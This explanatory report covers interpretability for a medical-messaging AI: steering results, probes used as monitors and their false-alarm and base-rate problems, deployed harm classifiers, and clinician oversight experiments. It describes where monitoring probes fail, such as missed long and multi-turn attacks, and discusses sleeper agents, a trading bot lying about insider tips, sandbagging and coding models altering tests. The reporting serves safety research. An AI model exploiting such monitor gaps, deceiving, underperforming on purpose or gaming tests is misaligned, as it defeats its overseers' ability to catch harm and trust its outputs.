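A study of medical question answering seems at first to show the opposite. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) trained an SAE on layer 19 of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, then amplified the features that were most active around words typical of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of US licensing exams, and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA, which draws its questions from research abstracts. A third benchmark showed a consistent positive trend.

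The gain on MedQA is about 37 questions. It fits the pattern because the researchers strengthened a general habit of reasoning and didn't target any particular medical mistake. Steering also made the written reasoning much longer, although length didn't correlate with accuracy. The study didn't compare steering these features with steering random ones or with prompting the model to reason more carefully, so it can't show that finding these features was necessary. For a hospital, the choice of model would matter far more than steering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, answered 95% of the same questions correctly without steering, and Liu and colleagues traced 26 of its 63 errors to missing figures or ambiguous wording in the benchmark.

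The clinic needs to correct individual errors in replies to real patients' messages without changing the correct replies, and none of these successes involved that task. The closest attempts were the triage study and another researcher's tests of 29 steering set-ups on medical exam questions, and they mostly failed.

### Control without an explanation

Developers can prompt or fine-tune a model without knowing what happens inside it. In the two-number example, fine-tuning could teach the model to subtract the second number instead of adding it, and to recommend an ambulance when the result is above 1 instead of above 3. All four replies would then be correct. Training would make these changes by reducing errors on labelled examples, and the developer would not need to know that either number existed.

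Developers can also control what a model learns in the first place. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered information related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering the training documents produced a stronger result than most steering studies can offer.

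Prompting and fine-tuning also fail. Models can lose track of instructions in long conversations, and a prompt doesn't constrain anyone who can remove it. Fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour without erasing the underlying ability, so later training on an unrelated task can bring the behaviour back. Barez and colleagues add that when such a safeguard fails, behavioural tests don't reveal which part of the model was responsible. For example, if a clinic's prompt mentions swelling after new tablets, a test would show that the model still misses swelling after a bee sting, but not why.

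The lack of an explanation is a disadvantage when something goes wrong, but it doesn't justify choosing steering over a prompt that works better. An explanation can also be useful without steering. For example, before fine-tuning, researchers can measure how far each training example lies along a persona vector and flag those likely to instil the trait it represents. The developer can then remove those examples and train as usual.

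## Using internal signals to monitor a model without changing it

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all aim to improve the model's replies. The clinic could instead accept that some replies will be wrong and use a probe to decide which ones a nurse should check. This is the main response to the disappointing results of steering, because a probe can flag a reply using a signal inside the model even if the model itself doesn't use that signal.

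The triage study gives a rough idea of what flags could add. The best steering vector corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards. Basu and colleagues' probe made 15 errors in total, so it would have flagged at least 64 of those 79, or at least 24 of the 39 that still count as missed under the refined list of phrases. Few of the study's hazards came from real messages, so these minimums may not hold in a clinic's inbox. Someone would also have to act on a flag before it corrected anything.

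### From a score to an action

A monitoring probe usually scores every token in a text and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. The software flags the text if

σ(combined score) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. In the earlier example, the probe gave the message about swollen lips a 73% probability of being an emergency. A threshold of 50% would flag it and a threshold of 80% would not. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies and raises more false alarms.

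The developer must also decide what a flag does. It can hold the reply until a nurse has read it, block the reply, or send the message to a slower and more accurate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a message through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it as harmful if the score is above the higher one. A large language model decides the cases in between. In a clinic, blocking is safe only if the patient then reaches a person, because someone with swollen lips who gets no reply is no better off.

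The nurse could save time by reading only the messages where the probe detects danger and the reply doesn't recommend urgent care. But software would have to work out what each reply recommends. The triage study's first list of phrases seems to have got this wrong for about 40 hazards.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a probe has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on p, the share of messages that are emergencies:

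share correct = (sensitivity × p)/(sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For 100,000 messages, this gives:

| Emergencies among the messages | Emergencies flagged | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 36% | 34,200 | 3,200 | 91% |
| 6% | 5,700 | 4,700 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the triage study, 36% of all cases were hazards, but only 6% of the real messages were. The same probe's flags would therefore be far more likely to be correct in the study than in the inbox, even if its sensitivity and specificity didn't change. If both are 95%, each flag multiplies the odds of an emergency by 0.95/0.05, or 19. This raises odds of 6 to 94 to slightly better than even, but odds of 1 to 999 to only 19 to 999.

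A monitor can be useful even if 98% of its flags are false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, the nurse would read about 54 flagged messages for each emergency found, which is much less work than reading the whole inbox. But a nurse who finds nothing in the first 50 may start to skim. For half of the flags to be correct when emergencies are this rare, the probe would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

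AUROC is a poor guide to whether a probe can reach that level, because it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Rates between 0.1% and 1% make up less than a hundredth of that range, but over a million harmless messages, a 0.1% rate produces 1,000 false alarms and a 1% rate produces 10,000. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. A clinic could instead ask for the probe's sensitivity at the false-alarm rate its nurses can handle.

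### Probes on live traffic

AI companies already use probes to detect people seeking help with serious harm. The main appeal of probes is that they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a weighted sum of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

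Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

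The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. That is about 110 escalations for each refusal, which the second classifier can handle with little computation. The system's computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its original classifiers.

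Anthropic's announcement also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The probe clearly reduced the computation needed, but it probably contributed little to this drop. In the paper's comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused only 0.036%. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system refused correctly, though the difference is small if such requests are very rare.

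Testers who tried to defeat the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. One weakness is too few to establish an improvement, because the 95% interval for the new system's rate, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, includes the previous system's rate of 0.019.

Google DeepMind has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. In the research behind them, Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to recognise because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier and made a similar number of errors overall. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores, the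 combined error was lower than that of either one alone, although the margins of error were wide.

They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds, again because attacks are rare. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of the probe's flags would be correct.

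These are the strongest results so far for interpretability methods in deployment, but they are fairly specific. Both companies trained probes to recognise harmful requests or exchanges, using thousands of labels supplied by experts or other models. That task is closer to flagging a patient's message as dangerous than to recognising that a reply is medically wrong, since the model may contain no internal sign of a mistake it has no information about. The results also don't show whether the model uses the signal, although Anthropic compares the probe's readings to the model's "gut intuitions".

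### When the messages change

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, with some striking failures:

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
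| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The first probe missed almost every long attack because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose a patient describes an emergency in 20 consecutive tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a message of 50 tokens, the average is (20×4 − 30×1)/50 = 1, so a probe with a cut-off of 0 flags it. If the patient pastes in her medical history and the message grows to 2,000 tokens, the average falls to (20×4 − 1,980×1)/2,000 = −0.95, and the probe misses the emergency even though the activations still contain the information about it.

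Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gives 4 in both cases. But a long text also has many more harmless passages that could score highly. The second probe in the table, which uses a similar method, flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe keeps the short windows but learns how much weight to give each token within them, which avoided most of these false alarms. It still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Training another design directly on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

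A clinic's probe could fail in the same way on a long email thread, and the clinic might not notice from the average error if most messages are short.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

A probe built from a few named sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might ignore accidental patterns in the training messages and so work better on new ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by training probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training set. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it has.

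Plain linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features together could, and they worked on similar prompts but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

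The SAEs did help the researchers notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a bracket at the end, which they removed before the comparison. That cleaning may explain part of the plain probes' success, although the researchers think they could have found the problem without the SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on 113 classification tasks. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary classifiers and then from the same set with SAE probes added. With plenty of data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They didn't help when data were scarce or one class was rare. When labels were noisy, they did no better than logistic regression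 in a direct comparison. On eight tasks where the researchers changed the kind of input, such as its language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature that seemed to represent equipment for scientific experiments.

Plain probes currently work better than SAEs for monitoring, although they explain less. A developer can reasonably use SAEs to inspect the training data and a plain probe to raise flags.

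The near-perfect scores on one unfamiliar set of prompts don't guarantee success on another. In the Gemini study, the linear probe that averaged its scores missed 70% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, subjects and ways of combining scores.

### Probes for deception

Strategic deception is the behaviour that many safety researchers most want to detect. A model deceives strategically when it tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a test because it expects a poor score to get it released. This is much harder to label than whether a message describes an emergency, which three physicians can usually agree on.

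In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. In one of their test scenarios, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. Kramár and colleagues cite this work as showing that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent.

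Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can know this yet, because testing a detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive, and researchers have hardly any. Chughtai and Nanda also worked on the Gemini probes, so their doubts don't come from a general distrust of the method.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Similarly, a sleeper agent may only be responding to its trigger as it was trained to. To tell whether a model intends to deceive, researchers would have to vary what it believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

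A model that gives a false answer may also be role-playing. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess who would write prompts from this benchmark, it often said an AI safety researcher. The trading scenario has the same weakness because it also gives the model an elaborate character to play.

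A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had accepted what the prompt said, the claim was a mistake rather than a lie, and a good deception detector should not flag it.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Some models write out a plan to deceive before they answer, so researchers can clearly label the answer as deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases might just be recognising the written plan, which anyone could find by reading the text. Researchers could also look for statements the model knows to be false, or train a false belief into it, but they would still have to establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic ones,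 but they argue that nobody could confirm this without strategic examples.

This doesn't show that deception probes fail. A developer can still use a flag as a reason to read a transcript closely, because a false alarm takes up only the reader's time. The absence of flags is much weaker evidence, because developers can measure false alarms on ordinary conversations but need confirmed cases of deception to measure how often a probe misses it. If a probe caught all of ten confirmed cases, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, and with no confirmed cases there is no lower bound. Smith and colleagues see more promise in concrete behaviours that researchers can verify, such as a coding model altering tests so that its program passes.

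### Testing a monitor before relying on it

A small probe study can show that a signal exists, but a clinic needs to know how many emergencies a fixed threshold would miss in its own inbox. Kramár and colleagues provide a useful example of how to do part of this work. They set their thresholds on one collection of prompts and measured errors on different kinds of prompts. For instance, none of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold involved coding, but all the harmless short prompts in the test did. They also reported errors separately for each type of prompt, which made the 99% failure on long attacks easier to see. A clinic's developer could set the threshold on messages from one practice, test it on messages from another, and report results separately for long threads, second-language speakers and parents writing about children.

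The clinic should then run the probe in shadow for some weeks, with nurses handling messages as usual. This would show how many flags to expect and, once nurses had checked them, how many were correct. Misses are much harder to count because they are among the unflagged messages. With 95% sensitivity and specificity and an emergency rate of 6%, a reviewer would have to read about 300 unflagged messages to find one missed emergency. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 19,000. For rare emergencies, the developer will probably have to add known cases to the test, preferably real ones from past records, since invented ones may be easier to detect.

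Updating the model requires a new test and probably a new probe, since the old probe was fitted to the old model's activations. People who have a reason to evade a monitor may adapt to it, making it less effective than it was in testing.

The threshold should also depend on how many messages the staff can read. At an emergency rate of 6%, the example probe would flag 104 of every 1,000 messages. If the nurses have time for only 50, the clinic must either raise the threshold and miss more emergencies or hire more nurses. A test that includes the nurses would show how many flagged emergencies they recognise, and whether they do so before the patient receives the wrong reply.

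## Whether explanations help people catch errors in medicine and other regulated fields

A nurse who opens a flagged message still has to judge whether the model's reply is wrong. The clinic's software could help by highlighting the words that most influenced the reply. If it highlights "new tablets" in the message about swollen lips, the nurse may realise that the model treated the swelling as an ordinary side effect and did not account for the hoarse voice. But she may also find the highlighting reassuring, because new tablets are obviously relevant, and approve the reply.

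This kind of highlighting is a post hoc explanation, meaning a separate method produces it after the model has answered. For images, it is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the areas that most affected the output. Hardly anyone seems to have tested probes or SAE features with clinicians, so most evidence about human oversight concerns saliency maps and written reasons.

### Replace the model, validate it or explain it

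In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. Any explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether it disagrees on the case at hand.

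An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only factors like these.

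She prefers a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). A defendant could check three rules for such a mistake and contest the result. A judge could also see that the rules, like COMPAS, ignore how serious the current crime is.

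Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate than complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. The clinic's messages are harder because they are free text. The clinic could give patients a form and apply rules such as "call an ambulance if the lips are swollen and the voice has changed", but somebody would have to write a rule for every danger. Language models with interpretable parts exist, but the one in the triage study could hardly distinguish hazards from harmless cases.

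In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but object that a user looking at one case often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, for instance, the doctor doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place.

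Cinà and colleagues defend explanations, though they would use a simple model wherever one works. They argue that medicine doesn't have to choose between explanation and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can go out of date, so it helps if explanations let developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. They say a model is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because they need to know how it can fail. They reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. The kidney problem is less serious for health records, where an explanation might cite a patient's glucose level, which a doctor can check.

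A sepsis-prediction model made by the health-records company Epic shows why finding faults may take more than an accuracy figure. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) recounts a 2021 investigation that found the model performed worse than Epic claimed. The model also relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as having ordered a test. Validation at another hospital would reveal the poor performance, but discovering the shortcut requires asking which inputs the model relies on.

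Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors' accounts of their own judgements often don't match how they reached them either, yet colleagues rely on those accounts. Clinicians also need some way to settle disagreements with a model, and reasons to give patients when they accept its advice. Hatherley and colleagues would combine explanations with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. They acknowledge that this information alone can sometimes justify accepting or overriding an output, so much of the benefit may come from it rather than from the explanations.

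Explanations could also help assign responsibility. If the patient with swollen lips comes to harm, her family may ask whether the developer, the clinic or the nurse who approved the reply was at fault. A record showing that the model ignored the hoarse voice would be relevant. But it would have to be accurate, because an explanation like ProPublica's could lead people to blame the harm on something the model didn't do.

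### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

If the nurse is the safeguard, explanations have to make her better at rejecting wrong replies. An experiment can easily miss this by reporting only how many decisions were correct. For a yes-or-no decision,

share correct = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, F is the share of right advice that people follow, and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject. If the AI is usually right, people can improve their score by following it more often, even if they get worse at noticing its mistakes. For the patient with swollen lips only R counts, because the model's reply was wrong.

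Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw written explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
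|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (F) | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected (R) | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions, by the formula | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, which just passed the researchers' planned one-sided test. Decisions improved because people followed correct advice more often. The odds ratio for rejecting wrong advice was 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.20, so the explanations could have made people somewhat better or worse at rejecting it. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, and people had followed and rejected advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the explanations would have lowered the share of correct decisions from 47.5% to 46.9%. In the experiment itself, anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 75% on average.

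Mishra and colleagues also tried showing participants more of how the AI had reached its advice. Some participants saw one assessment based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications, along with the overall advice. This raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants treated agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was correct, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed.

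Buying a car is very different from triage, and the participants were not professionals. The result is still a reason for caution if a clinic wants to show nurses several readings from inside the same model, because a shared mistake can make two readings agree.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the clinical experiments here, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the AI was systematically biased by design. Some participants saw only the AI's predictions,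 while others also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations reduced the loss by only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Because that interval includes recovering more than half of the lost accuracy, Jabbour and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval does exclude a full recovery, even though the explanations made the bias visible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed the AI attending to irrelevant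 features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Newer studies have mostly found that explanations have small average effects. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations, though the last improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model alone was off by an average of 9.4 days.

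Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which meant relying on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's and not when it was worse. The rate rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, again not significantly. The effect varied widely between participants. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing the explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors than before, and nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly on average. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The choice of statistical test made this more likely, because the test was designed for comparing separate groups and is usually less sensitive when the same people take part in every stage.

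The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant.

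Some experiments have had better results. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. Experts in that study were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, as human oversight requires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes another clinical study in which explanations improved a combined score for agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports, and the AI's explanation led them to the right answer on some tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong.

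These results show that explanations can help. Expertise may account for some of the difference. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. It may also matter whether the user can check the explanation. A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of a lung and see whether it contains a lesion. But the clinicians in the Michigan experiment could also see the highlighted areas, so being able to check is evidently not enough.

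People may accept advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The AI may not have caused all such errors, though. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions with physicians whose suggestions were hidden. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and many of the physicians who saw the wrong suggestion would probably have made the mistake anyway.

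To learn whether highlighting helps its own nurses, the clinic could mix replies known to be wrong with correct ones and compare how many wrong replies the nurses reject with and without highlighting. It could also test having nurses record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice, as Hatherley and colleagues recommend. This takes more effort, but the nurse then has to notice the swollen lips before she reads that mild swelling is common.

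### Engineers who can change the model

An engineer can use an explanation to change the model, while a nurse can only accept or reject its reply. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An SAE divided CLIP's activations into features, and a web tool ranked the features by their estimated influence on a prediction. The participants first studied the rankings, then got sliders that could set a feature anywhere from off to double its original strength.

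In one task, words written on a picture misled CLIP. One participant reduced CLIP's confidence in "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raised its confidence in the correct answer, "banana", to 80%. In the other task, CLIP chose a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture. All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, taking an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second.

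This study tested steering more than finding errors, because the tool displayed the correct label beside each picture, so participants always knew that the prediction was wrong and what it should have been. One participant corrected the first task's prediction after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible, so a successful correction didn't prove that the person understood the failure. The study used only four pictures with fairly obvious problems, and everybody succeeded, so it can't show how the tool would perform on harder ones.

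No one repaired the model either. Switching off a feature that responds to writing may correct CLIP's prediction for the banana but make it worse at reading road signs. Three participants said that correcting individual predictions didn't guarantee success on others, and three worried that changing one feature might affect the rest. One considered the method too uncertain for medical uses where patients' lives are at stake.

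### What EU and US rules ask

Most requirements in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, so the clinic's model could well qualify.

Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that include information on the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight.

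Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

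These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which doesn't bind manufacturers, recommends that they describe the model, its data, its test results and the information that users will receive. Basu and colleagues interpret the guidance to mean that clinicians should be able to identify when a model errs. In 2021, the FDA and regulators from Canada and Britain published principles saying that developers should consider how well the clinician and the AI perform together, as well as how the model performs alone.

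A 2016 US law excludes some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software. The clinic's model sends its replies to patients, so it wouldn't meet the law's conditions. Hackstadt reports that the FDA exempted certain decision-support tools in January 2026.

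### Informing users and showing that oversight works

A developer can fully inform a clinic about a model's flaws without making the clinic any safer. Suppose the instructions say that the model misses half of all emergencies and that a nurse should check its replies. The clinic knows about the problem, but nobody has shown that nurses catch the emergencies the model misses. To show that, the developer would have to test nurses on replies that contain known mistakes.

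Article 13 mainly imposes a duty to inform. Article 14 requires more, because a system that nobody could effectively oversee would not comply. But neither article sets the share of errors an overseer must catch or explicitly requires an experiment with the people who will oversee the system. The 2021 principles come closer to calling for evidence of how the nurse and the model perform together, but they are not binding.

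Basu and colleagues claim that the EU and FDA requirements rest on the premise that interpretability enables people to correct errors as well as detect them. This is only partly right for the EU Act, because an overseer can correct the outcome by rejecting a reply and calling the patient, or by switching the system off. Neither requires anyone to repair the model or look at its activations. The failure of steering in the triage study is therefore weak evidence about whether Article 14 can work.

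The rules seem to assume that a person with suitable information will notice errors often enough to act on them. The experiments give good reason to doubt this, at least for the explanations researchers have tested. The US exemption for decision-support software depends most directly on this assumption, because whether the FDA reviews the software depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the biased model misled clinicians even when they could see what it was focusing on.

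## How AI developers use interpretability findings before release

A clinic that uses a commercial language model usually can't examine its activations, so it depends on what the developer publishes, mainly the system card. This report is released with a new model and describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found. Anthropic's recent system cards for its Claude models are about 200 pages long and cover both interpretability work and behavioural tests. They also give the company's reasons for releasing a model or holding it back, so readers can check whether those reasons included an interpretability finding.

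### Where interpretability fits in the decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes how the company decided to release the model in February 2026. Specialist teams first tested whether it could do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or do the whole job of a junior AI researcher. They wrote a report, which another internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards the model needed under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks.

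As evidence for this step, Anthropic names automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, attempts by experts to misuse it, and outside assessments, but not interpretability. Interpretability work appears in a separate alignment assessment, which examines whether the model tends to deceive people, help with harm or otherwise act against its developer's intentions. Experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, ran automated tests that produced tens or hundreds of thousands more, and analysed the model's activations in several ways. They judged Opus 4.6 to be as well aligned as any frontier model on most dimensions. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour had increased, but Anthropic states that none reached a level that affected its deployment assessment.

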